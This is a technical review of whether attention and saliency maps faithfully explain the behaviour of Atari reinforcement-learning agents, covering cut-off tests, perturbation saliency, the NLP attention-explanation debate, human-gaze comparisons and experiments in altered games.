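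The trained agents also played modified games. Agents with and without the mask scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. When the opponent's paddle stopped moving whenever the ball travelled towards the agent, the unmasked agent's score fell to −4.4, while the masked agent still scored 20. The unmasked agent had apparently learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. But masking didn't always make agents more adaptable. In a version of River Raid with a straight river, the masked agent scored 2,904, while the agent that received the whole screen scored 6,689.

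## Whether the attention maps show what the agent uses

The best argument that attention maps explain an agent's moves comes from the design of the DeepMind agent. A good score isn't enough to show this. The agent computes its four queries before a new frame arrives, so that frame can affect the policy and the value estimate only through the answers to those queries. A cell with no weight in any of the four maps adds nothing to the answers. Mott and colleagues argue that this makes it more certain than with other saliency methods that the highlighted regions cause the agent's actions, though they concede that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

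Soft DARQN has the same bottleneck, with one weighted sum instead of four. RS-Rainbow doesn't, because its later layers receive every region separately.

The DeepMind agent's policy LSTM also receives the previous reward, so a little information about the game bypasses the attention bottleneck. If a shot destroys an enemy, the reward indicates to the LSTM that something scored, even if no head gave the enemy any weight.

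### The cut-off test

A softmax never gives a cell a weight of zero, and with 540 cells, many faint weights can add up to most of the total. In the most extreme case, where one cell has the peak weight and the other 539 each have just under a tenth of it, the picture would show one bright spot, but the dim cells would hold 98% of the weight.

To check for this, Mott and colleagues reran trained agents without the faint weights. In each map, they set every weight below t times the peak to zero, then rescaled the rest to sum to 1:

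Ã(i, j) = A(i, j) if A(i, j) ≥ t × max A, otherwise 0
A′(i, j) = Ã(i, j) / Σ Ã(i′, j′)

The weights in the four-region Seaquest example were 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. With t = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.081, so the last two become zero and the first two become 0.88 and 0.12.

The table gives the score at t = 0.1 as a percentage of the normal score, from 15 runs at each setting. The last column is calculated on the assumption that each published uncertainty is one standard error.

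| Game | Relative score | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% | 66% to 110% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% | 63% to 115% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% | 58% to 174% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% | 74% to 122% |

The results rule out a collapse in performance, so these agents don't depend mainly on faint weights. But the results don't establish Mott and colleagues' stronger conclusion that performance does not degrade, because a loss of a third in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man would still fit the data. Averaging the four results, with more weight on the precise ones, gives about 93% ± 7%, which is compatible with no loss or with a loss of a fifth.

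The test also has little effect on a head that spreads its weight widely. If all 540 weights are equal, the cut-off removes none of them. In Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, some heads were sharply peaked and others were diffuse, but the paper doesn't report how much weight the cut-off removed from each. Even if the agent uses the bright area of a diffuse head, we may learn little from this, because that area could be most of the screen.

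The test also doesn't show which of the bright regions the agent needs, since it keeps them all. The opposite test would remove the attention peak. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does this with a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, deleting the sentences with the highest attention scores and checking whether the predictions change. In an Atari agent, an experimenter would have to remove the neighbouring cells as well, because their patches overlap. Comparing action probabilities frame by frame would also help, since an agent can make different moves and still earn the same score.

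### Blurring the screen in Ms. Pac-Man

Mott and colleagues also compared the attention maps with perturbation saliency, the blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues introduced. They let an agent play for more than 200 frames, then gave it the final frame repeatedly, each time with a blur at a different point. They did this for the attention agent and for the feedforward baseline, and measured the effect on the policy and on the value estimate separately. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the blur had the largest effect in these places:

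| Output | Feedforward baseline | Attention agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The area around Ms. Pac-Man | The same area, in a sharper patch that matches one head |
| Value estimate | Mostly the score display | Paths further ahead, matching a different head |

The difference between the two heads is useful because the blur can show whether a head affects the next move, the prediction of reward or both, which an attention map can't show.

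The match between saliency and attention is less impressive because the design makes it likely. The blur comes too late to change the queries and can alter only the cells whose patches it touches. If those cells have almost no weight, the blur can affect the output only by changing their keys enough to shift the weights. Saliency should therefore be low in the dark parts of the attention map, even if the agent's memory contains important information about what is there.

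The comparison between the two agents is also uneven because only the attention agent retains information from the earlier, unblurred frames. A smaller salient area in the attention agent could mean that it uses a smaller part of the frame, or that it already has the rest in memory.

Mott and colleagues also departed from the original method by measuring changes in the action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues had measured changes in the raw action scores, which gave them sharper pictures. When one action already has nearly all the probability, a substantial change in the scores barely alters the probabilities. With two actions, for example, widening the gap between their scores from 3.9 to 4.6 raises the likelier action's probability only from 98% to 99%. Measuring probabilities can therefore make a region look unimportant just because the agent already strongly favored one action.

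The published evidence consists of selected frames and videos, with no numerical measure of how well the two kinds of map agree.

### What a highlighted cell may contain

The main gap in the case for the maps is that the ConvLSTM, which comes before the attention, can bring information into a cell from outside the pixels beneath it. A viewer would naturally read the cell's weight as applying only to those pixels. After one step, a cell covers the 36 × 36 pixels given earlier. At each later step, based on the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, the ConvLSTM also receives its own previous output from a window 3 cells across, which adds another 8 pixels on each side.

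After n steps, the patch of screen that can influence a cell is therefore 20 + 16n pixels wide, until it reaches the edges. For a cell near the middle of the screen, at 15 steps per second:

| Steps | Play time | Patch | Share of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 s | 36 × 36 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 68 × 68 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.33 s | 100 × 100 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.67 s | 160 × 180 | 86% |

Crossing the whole grid takes 26 steps from top to bottom and 19 from side to side. A head that highlights Ms. Pac-Man could thus be reading information about a ghost that was on the other side of the maze a second earlier, if the ConvLSTM had carried that information into her cell. The attention map would look the same whether or not this had happened. Neither test can detect it, because the cut-off test leaves the bright cells' contents unchanged and the saliency comparison blurs only the latest frame.

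The design permits all of this, but no result in the paper shows that it happens. There is some reason to doubt that it happens on a large scale, since a query can fetch distant content directly. But information does sometimes spread this way. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) describes a toy text task with sequences of 40 words, one of which is the keyword. When the model trained for too long with equal attention weights, information about the keyword spread to the hidden states of other words, and the last position ended up with the strongest signal. Highlighting the last word would then be misleading, because the important information there came from another word.

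Transformers also mix information between positions, and researchers have ways to trace this mixing. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains one of them, attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the part of the signal that skips the attention step, and multiplies the results across layers. If two positions each divide their attention equally between themselves and the other, the averaged matrix gives each position 75% from itself and 25% from the other. After two layers, a position gets 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% from itself and 37.5% from the other. The ConvLSTM mixes cells through filters and gates, which don't come with a matrix of these shares, so rollout can't be applied to it directly.

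An experimenter could test directly whether the bright cells contain information from elsewhere on the screen. They could record a stretch of Ms. Pac-Man and make a copy with a distant ghost erased from some of the older frames, leaving the latest frame identical. They would then run both versions through the vision network and apply the same queries and attention weights to each. Any difference in the answers must have come through the ConvLSTM's memory. If the area around the ghost's old position has no weight and the answers still differ, the bright cells contain information from elsewhere, and a change in the action probabilities would show that the agent uses it. A cruder test is to retrain the agent with ConvLSTM filters one cell wide, so that information can't move between cells, and see whether its scores and maps change.

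Soft DARQN doesn't have this problem. Its region vectors come from the latest frame alone, although each covers 18% of the screen.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers who work on text had a similar argument in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these models pass the words through a recurrent network and take a weighted sum of its hidden states, much as the DeepMind agent takes a weighted sum of its ConvLSTM's output. The main results are for models that use additive attention scores, as DARQN does.

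Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between attention and gradients was 0.44 for negative film reviews and 0.42 for hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, the figures rose to 0.67 and 0.75. Attention weights matched importance much better when the network had not mixed the inputs beforehand, which bears directly on the ConvLSTM.

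They then altered the attention weights of trained models while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights at random 100 times often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model gave the same probability that the review was negative. For positive diabetes cases, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

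Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's attention weights aren't set independently, because the component that computes them is trained together with the rest of the model. Nobody had shown that a real model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

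Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They found such models, but the weights differed less than those from the earlier search, which had treated each text separately. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes words one at a time. On the diabetes notes, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.503 with the imitator's. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

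#### How much of this applies to the Atari agents

In the DeepMind agent, each attention map has 540 weights and produces an answer of 184 numbers. Keeping the answer and the total weight fixed imposes 185 conditions, which leaves at least 355 independent ways to alter the map without changing what the LSTM receives. A sharply peaked map has little room for such changes because its tiny weights can't fall much further, while a diffuse map has more.

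But the agent can't produce most of these alternatives, because its map for a given frame depends on a query of 72 numbers. A different query will also generally produce a different answer. Both points favour Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, but they don't settle the matter, because the LSTM may respond in the same way to two different answers. Mott and colleagues don't report testing shuffled weights or searching for alternatives.

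Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed a preliminary check that would be easy to apply to Atari agents, in which the same model is trained with its attention weights fixed at equal values. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they stopped using that dataset to test whether attention explains anything. Enduro may be a similar case, since agents with and without memory-driven queries performed equally well there. That result makes Enduro a questionable choice for showing what attention contributes, although it doesn't replace the check, because none of those agents had equal weights.

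Other work on text supports a middle position. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important an input is. Gradients often predicted the effect of removing an attention weight better than the weight's size did.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) continues the dispute. It distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which identify what the model uses. It recounts earlier findings that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for a task. In the DeepMind agent, every head's weights sum to 1, so the brightness of the maps can't show which head matters most. Later layers could also ignore a head whose map looks sensible. Replacing one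 head's answer with its average over many frames would show how much the agent depends on that head.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses an experiment that would also suit an Atari agent. It shifts between 16% and 24% of the attention in language models, confirms the shift, and then checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without this confirmation, unchanged behaviour could mean that the intervention had failed to shift attention.

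### Claims without experiments

In reinforcement learning, the strongest criticism came from Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed 90 papers that cited common saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, from 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. They counted attention maps as a type of saliency map.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
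|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

In the survey's appendix, which lists every claim, five of the nine attention claims come from Mott and colleagues and four from Nikulin and colleagues. The zero in the last column is slightly unfair to Mott and colleagues' DeepMind paper, which tested one agent's response to a fish spliced into the image in Seaquest. The survey doesn't mention that experiment and marks the paper's general claim that agents attend to players and enemies as untested.

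The survey lists RS-Rainbow's pictures under gradient maps. They account for 17 of the 46 claims surveyed, more than any other paper's, and none of the 17 has further evidence. The survey doesn't include DARQN.

Atrey and colleagues found some claims that no experiment could refute. One, from a paper on DQN, was that the agent had "misunderstood" a diver in Seaquest as an enemy. They recommend stating such ideas in a fixed form:

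{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

For example, one could claim that the ball in Breakout is salient, so the agent has learned to predict where it will land and moves the paddle there early. The claim is false if the paddle still goes to the original landing spot after the experimenter changes the ball's direction.

The kind of change matters as well. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three:

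| Intervention | Pixels change? | Game state changes? | Concept under study changes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring a symmetrical layout |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the player |

Blurring is usually a distortion. It can produce an image that the game would never draw, so the network's response may be weak evidence of how it plays normally. A fat-hand intervention changes more than the experimenter intended. Teleporting Ms. Pac-Man away from a ghost also changes which pellets and walls are near her, and any of these changes could explain a new move. A semantics-preserving intervention alters the game but keeps the concept being tested the same, which avoids both problems. An agent that has learned the concept should respond in the same way.

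The researchers made such changes with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can directly set the state, including object positions and the score. The game then draws the new image itself, so it looks like any other frame. They compared the agent's behaviour and the average saliency in a box around each object of interest with what the claim predicted. In three case studies on Breakout and Amidar, the results did not support the explanations based on the maps.

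Those agents had no attention layer or recurrent memory, and the maps were of the other three types. The case studies therefore show that people can easily misread saliency maps, but they don't measure how reliable attention maps are. Atrey and colleagues expect much of their method to carry over to recurrent agents, but warn against repeated interventions because these agents can retain information about earlier ones. For DARQN or the DeepMind agent, an experimenter could save the recurrent state, make one change, record the response, and restore the saved state before the next change.

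### Comparisons with human gaze

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with where people look. Nikulin and colleagues used Atari-HEAD, a dataset with 44 hours of play in 16 games and eye-tracker recordings of the players. They gave the recorded frames to their trained networks and compared the resulting attention maps with human gaze in five games.

One of their measures is normalised scanpath saliency (NSS):

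NSS = Σ f(i, j) ŝ(i, j) / Σ f(i, j)

Here f counts how often the player looked at each pixel, and ŝ is the map rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An NSS of 1 means that the pixels people looked at were, on average, one standard deviation brighter than the map's mean. A random map scores about 0.

| Game | DARQN without LSTM | RS layer | FLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
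| Enduro | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.59 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Seaquest | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | 1.90 | 1.78 | 1.66 |

Nikulin and colleagues conclude that all their models did better than chance and that none was clearly best. The first conclusion needs qualifying because people tend to look at certain parts of the screen in every frame, so a map can score well just by being bright there. The overlapping patches in these maps add to the problem by brightening the middle of the screen. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by measuring how well a map distinguishes where a player looked in one frame from where players looked in other frames. Chance is 0.5, and in Seaquest, DARQN without its LSTM scored 0.502 and FLS scored 0.453.

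Closer resemblance to human gaze was not associated with better play either. Of the three networks in the table, FLS had the highest game score in all five games, though its lead in Breakout was narrow. Its attention map was the most human-like, as measured by NSS, only in Enduro.

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison using PPO agents that had no attention layer. They made perturbation saliency maps for 100 frames from each of six games. The agents reached situations that the human players never had, so the researchers trained a separate network on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real human gaze.

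Guo and colleagues used two measures to compare the agents' maps with where people look. The correlation coefficient (CC) penalises a map equally for missing what people look at and for highlighting something else. The Kullback–Leibler divergence mainly penalises misses. They included it because people can keep track of an object without looking at it, so a region they don't look at may still matter to them.

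Average CC rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. During training, similarity to human gaze correlated with game score (0.813 on average), but this could easily happen without one causing the other, since both tend to increase as training goes on. The correlation was also positive across fully trained agents that used several different algorithms, averaging 0.631 over five games.

The starting value of 0.170 means that an untrained network's saliency map already resembles human gaze to some extent, apparently because both respond to conspicuous objects. Some resemblance therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned anything about the game. The frames just before an agent lost a life give a stronger reason for caution. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were closer to human gaze in those frames than in ordinary ones. In one example, the map highlights both Ms. Pac-Man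 and a ghost, as a person's gaze would, but the agent still runs into the ghost. Guo and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the agent detected the right objects and chose a bad action, though they also say that confirming a causal explanation requires counterfactual tests.

A map can also be accurate even if it looks nothing like human gaze. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's moves and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely action. Control agents received random hints. The two groups could not be told apart by their play, but the saliency maps of the agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels. A person who didn't know the code would have no reason to look there, so a comparison with human gaze would have given the correct maps a lower score. Repeating the experiment with an attention agent would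 test its maps in a case where the experimenter knows in advance what they should show, which the published tests have not done.

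## Reported behaviour: tracking the player and enemies

All three papers report that their agents follow the player's character, its enemies or both. Most of the evidence consists of selected frames:

| Agent | Reported pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard DARQN | In Seaquest, attention stays on an enemy until the submarine destroys it | One short sequence |
| Soft DARQN | In Seaquest, some attention goes to enemies near the submarine, then most of it to the submarine as it surfaces | One short sequence |
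| RS-Rainbow | One gaze follows the player, while the other covers cars (Enduro), ghosts (Ms. Pac-Man) or a bear (Frostbite) | Selected frames from three games |
| DeepMind agent | Heads cover the player, enemies and power-ups | Selected frames and videos |

None of the papers counts how often these patterns occurred. Yang and colleagues write that one Enduro gaze follows the player's car "all the time" and that the other "nearly always" contains cars, but they call their frames illustrative. Mott and colleagues write that the most dominant pattern they observed was attention to task-relevant objects. Their main example shows two of the four heads in two games.

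A count would also need a baseline. An RS-Rainbow gaze can cover 18% of the screen. If Ms. Pac-Man's four ghosts were scattered independently, a randomly placed patch of that size would contain at least one ghost in 1 − 0.82⁴ = 55% of frames. A cell's patch in the DeepMind agent covers 4% of the screen after one step, which would lower the figure to 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15%.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for the gaze that follows Ms. Pac-Man herself. Yang and colleagues report that the gaze stays on her for the entire game, whereas a random patch would contain her in only 18% of frames. Enduro is weaker evidence because the player's car stays near the bottom of the screen, so a gaze fixed there would usually include it.

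### Detecting an enemy or tracking it

Sorokin and colleagues report that hard DARQN attends to an enemy "right up to the moment of its destruction". This may not involve memory. The enemy's features move across the grid with it and vanish when it explodes, so a network that simply gives enemies high scores would attend to them in the same way.

Two identical enemies would make a better test, because an agent that tracks one of them should keep attending to it when the other appears. DARQN would have difficulty doing this because its score for a region depends only on that region's features and the hidden state, so two regions with the same features always get the same score. The DeepMind agent can favour one of two identical enemies because its keys include position. In a real game, the enemies' surroundings usually differ enough to give DARQN some basis for telling them apart.

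A gaze can also cover an enemy without responding to it. In one Ms. Pac-Man sequence, an RS-Rainbow gaze rests on the last pellet in the maze. A red ghost appears beside the pellet, and Ms. Pac-Man turns away. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gaze detected the ghost and that Ms. Pac-Man changed course as a result. But the gaze was already on the pellet before the ghost arrived and did not move afterwards, so the pellet alone could explain the gaze's position.

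Some agents appear to ignore enemies. Atrey and colleagues quote Nikulin and colleagues' observation of an agent whose attention map lit up as soon as a few pixels of a target appeared at the left edge of the screen. The agent turned and shot that target, but it ignored others near the top, and its attention didn't follow them as they moved.

### Collisions in the smog

Yang and colleagues also use the gazes to explain mistakes, as in the Enduro smog mentioned earlier. The smog hides distant cars and leaves only the tail lights of nearer ones visible, and the agent occasionally hits another car. Because the gaze that usually covers the cars ahead drifts off the road, the researchers conclude that the agent has difficulty locating those cars.

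This is a correlation, and they don't report how many collisions occurred with and without smog. The poor image could cause both the drift and the collisions. The drift may also mean very little, because a gaze has to land somewhere even if no region stands out.

A wandering gaze may not be enough to cause collisions. Near the end of a day's race, the same gaze moves from the cars to the mileage board, but Yang and colleagues never saw a collision at that stage. They suggest that the game's predictability may explain this. The other gaze also still covers the player's car and the road immediately around it.

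An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the attention weights while keeping the weather fixed. If the agent crashed more often in clear weather when forced to use the weights it had produced in smog, the drift would matter. The poor image would be the better explanation if the agent crashed just as often in smog with its weights held on the road.

### The injected fish

Mott and colleagues went beyond selected frames in one test. Enemies in Seaquest arrive at regular times and in regular formations, so an agent could learn a fixed series of moves and happen to attend to the enemies along the way. To check whether their agent responded to what was on the screen, they added an enemy that the game had not produced:

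1. They spliced the image of a fish into the frames that the agent received. The fish existed only in these pixels, so the game didn't register it and the submarine's shots couldn't destroy it.
2. The fish came in from the left at the beginning of the episode, which never happens in training.
3. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away.
4. The fish was still there. The agent turned back and fired again.

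The published figure shows the altered frames beneath a sequence without the added fish.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary attention picture because the experimenters changed the screen. In normal play, the game's timing is regular, so a memorised schedule could produce both the attention and the attack. It can't explain an attack on a fish that arrived at the wrong time and place. The second shot is also evidence against a fixed routine that ends after one attack.

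Mott and colleagues interpret the second shot as a sign that the agent observed its failure to destroy the fish. A simpler possibility is that the fish, which was still visible, triggered the same response again without any memory of the first shot. Another is that the missing reward indicated a miss, since the policy LSTM also receives the previous reward. Removing the fish after the first shot would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the submarine still turned back, the visible fish could not be the reason.

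#### What the test leaves open

The test covers one game, and the paper doesn't report how many times the researchers ran it or how often the agent reacted. A single successful sequence shows that the agent can respond this way, but not that it usually does.

The fish was also familiar. A NeurIPS reviewer who found the test "extremely convincing" noted that it placed a known object at an unexpected time and location. A fish in a new place produces much the same features as any other fish, so a query that matches fish should match it there too. The test therefore gives little evidence about enemies that look unfamiliar. *JAXtari* (2026), a suite of modifiable Atari games, includes replacement sprites that turn the game's objects into single-colour rectangles without changing how the game works. An experimenter could use them to see whether an agent still attacks something that moves like a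 fish but doesn't look like one.

There was no irrelevant object for comparison either. The agent might turn and fire at anything that enters from the left. A diver would be a good control because the submarine should collect divers, not attack them. A meaningless shape of the same size and colour as the fish would show whether any new object triggers the same response.

Mott and colleagues didn't check whether the reaction disappears when the agent can't attend to the fish. The information may not have come through the bright spot in the published map, since another head could have given the fish a small weight, or the ConvLSTM could have moved the fish's features into a neighbouring cell.

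One way to test this is to run two copies of the vision network, one with the fish and one without, and apply the same queries to both. The agent then receives

a = Σ A_without(i, j) v_with(i, j)

where A_without is the attention map for the frame without the fish, and v_with holds the values for the frame with it. The fish is present in what the agent reads, but it can't attract any extra attention. If the submarine attacks anyway, it doesn't need the shift in attention. If the attack stops, the shift is probably part of the cause.

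#### Similar tests with the opposite result

The survey by Atrey and colleagues includes two comparable experiments by Annasamy and Sycara (2019) on a different agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, they added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its earlier moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular group of ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

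These agents seem to have memorised part of the game, which the fish test was meant to rule out. The test's result in Seaquest therefore can't replace tests in other games.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tested a claim about enemies in Amidar, where the player has to cover a network of passages without being caught. Their agent had no attention layer and no recurrent memory, so the results concern saliency maps, not attention maps. While watching it play, they noticed that enemies near the player tended to look more salient. They turned this into a hypothesis that can fail:

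enemies are salient ⟹ the agent has learned to recognise nearby enemies, resulting in successful avoidance

The researchers recorded 1,000 frames from one episode and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured saliency again. If the hypothesis is right, saliency should rise as an enemy gets closer, giving a negative correlation with distance.

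The table shows correlations for two kinds of saliency. Object saliency measures how much the output changes when an enemy is covered with the background colour, and perturbation saliency uses blurring instead.

| Enemy | Object, normal play | Object, enemy moved | Perturbation, normal play | Perturbation, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
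| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030. The paper gives a p-value of 0.35, which fits the smaller figure for 1,000 frames.)

In normal play, saliency tends to fall slightly as distance increases. All five perturbation correlations are negative and very unlikely to be due to chance, although even the largest accounts for only about 10% of the variation in saliency. Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency and distance are unrelated is therefore slightly too strong for normal play. But the relationship nearly disappears when the experimenters move the enemies, and only enemy 1 still shows a weak effect in the expected direction (p = 0.01). Most of the original pattern must have come from something else that varied with distance, such as where in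 the maze the enemies were.

The experiment undermines the explanation drawn from the maps, but it doesn't show that the agent fails to avoid enemies. The researchers measured how saliency changed when an enemy came closer, not whether the agent moved away. An equivalent test of the DeepMind agent would need to record both the attention weight on the enemy and the agent's next moves.

### Agents in altered games

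Newer experiments test behaviour directly by changing the game after training. They help show whether Atari agents respond to enemies as objects, but they don't test attention maps, because none of the agents discussed below has a learned attention layer.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) altered games by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory. These changes affect the game itself, unlike the injected fish, so a new or missing enemy alters how the game plays out.

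Their Pong example shows that a map can highlight the right objects and still mislead, because it doesn't show why the agent uses them. Maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play. As the masking experiment described earlier suggested, agents can come to rely on the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball and so indicates its height. When the opponent stood still after returning the ball, a PPO agent's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. PPO agents trained on the altered game reached 18.1, so it was not too hard to learn.

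Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended these tests to more games and agents. They also recruited people, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. The scores for agents are averages of the middle half of the results:

| Game | Version | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
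| Pong | Original | 19 | 18 | 9 | −15 |
| Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball | −15 | −15 | 6 | −12 |
| Amidar | Original | 867 | 1,052 | 1,215 | 115 |
| Amidar | Enemies become pigs | 480 | 1,313 | 1,122 | Not tested |
| Amidar | Player becomes a paint roller | 71 | 271 | 205 | 360 |
| Kangaroo | Original | 9,669 | 13,525 | 6,244 | 460 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2,431 |
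| Seaquest | Original | 5,916 | 1,836 | 951 | 2,626 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 268 | 0 | 0 | 12,192 |

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong results support this for DQN and PPO, but IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, with overlapping confidence intervals. The DeepMind attention agent also used IMPALA, but it has a different network and may not share this robustness. The human results in Pong are not a strong comparison, because people lost heavily in both versions.

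In Amidar, all three agents coped better with a change to the enemies than with a change to the player. PPO scored higher against the pigs, which could mean that it recognised them as enemies or that its route through the maze hardly depended on what the enemies looked like. i-DQN, a newer relative of DQN, showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell from 666 to 70 when the enemies changed, but only to 529 when the player changed.

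The collapses in Kangaroo and Seaquest are larger but harder to interpret. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and can earn points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes a source of reward that the agents had learned to use. Removing the enemies in Seaquest likewise removes the points for shooting them. Delfosse and colleagues found that even PPO agents trained from the start on the safe version of Kangaroo scored 0 after 10 million frames. The remaining rewards may be too hard for these agents to discover. The scores show that the agents depend on enemies for points, but they reveal little about how the agents detect or follow them.

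More recently, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained each of its agents five times on 13 Atari games, then tested them on altered HackAtari versions of those games.

#### Measuring how much each object matters

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined altered games with a per-object measure of saliency, which the attention papers lack. They summed the saliency inside each object's pixels, averaged it over a fixed set of 50 frames, and compared agents on the same frames. An object's size or colour would affect every agent's map, so it has less influence on the comparison.

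In Breakout, DQN agents ended training with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for PPO agents. Changing the colour of the bricks reduced DQN's score to almost nothing but left PPO's roughly the same. Changes to the score display and the wall, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on either agent's score. The fish test has no such control.

The researchers also built a version of Pong with two balls. For some agents, only the first ball affected the score. Others also earned a reward each time the second ball bounced off their paddle. After training, the first group had more saliency on the first ball and the second group had more on the second ball.

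Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents usually chose the ball with more saliency. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change this preference, so the agents apparently distinguished them by something other than colour. Agents that had never been rewarded for the second ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes went after it in the trials.

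## Reported behaviour: attending ahead of the player

Some of the published maps highlight places that the player hasn't reached yet, or that a ball or bullet is about to cross:

- In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, another maze game, heads of the DeepMind agent sweep along the corridors that lead away from the player. Mott and colleagues describe this as forward planning or scanning.
- In Breakout and Space Invaders, heads of the same agent put a spot of attention in the path of a ball or bullet. They call the spot a "trip-wire". The position-led query on the road ahead in Enduro produces a similar spot.
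- In Ms. Pac-Man, one RS-Rainbow gaze rests on the far exit of a warp tunnel as she enters it. These tunnels lead out of one side of the maze and back in on the other.
- In Breakout, soft DARQN's attention covers the path of the ball.

As with the enemies, most of this evidence consists of selected frames and videos. "Planning" could also mean several things here, and each would need different evidence:

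| Ability | What the agent does | What an experimenter should find |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ahead | Uses what is now in the places it will soon reach | Changing the contents of those places changes the agent's moves or its value estimate |
| Prediction | Represents what will be in those places later | The agent's memory contains the later position of a ghost or ball, and editing that information changes the move |
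| Comparing routes | Represents several routes and picks one | The memory also contains routes the agent rejects, and strengthening one of them makes the agent take it |

An agent can attend to the corridor ahead of the player without planning or predicting where a ghost will move. It may have learned just to turn back whenever there is a ghost in the corridor. Its value estimate predicts only total future reward, which doesn't require the agent to work out where the ghost is going.

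### Scanning the corridors

Mott and colleagues report scanning in games with a view from above, where the screen is a direct map of the game world. They write that in Ms. Pac-Man the agent makes sure there are no ghosts ahead, and that when it sees one, "another path is produced or executed". Producing a path is different from executing it, because if a new bright path appears in the attention map but Ms. Pac-Man stays on course, only the attention has changed. The paper doesn't count how often either happened.

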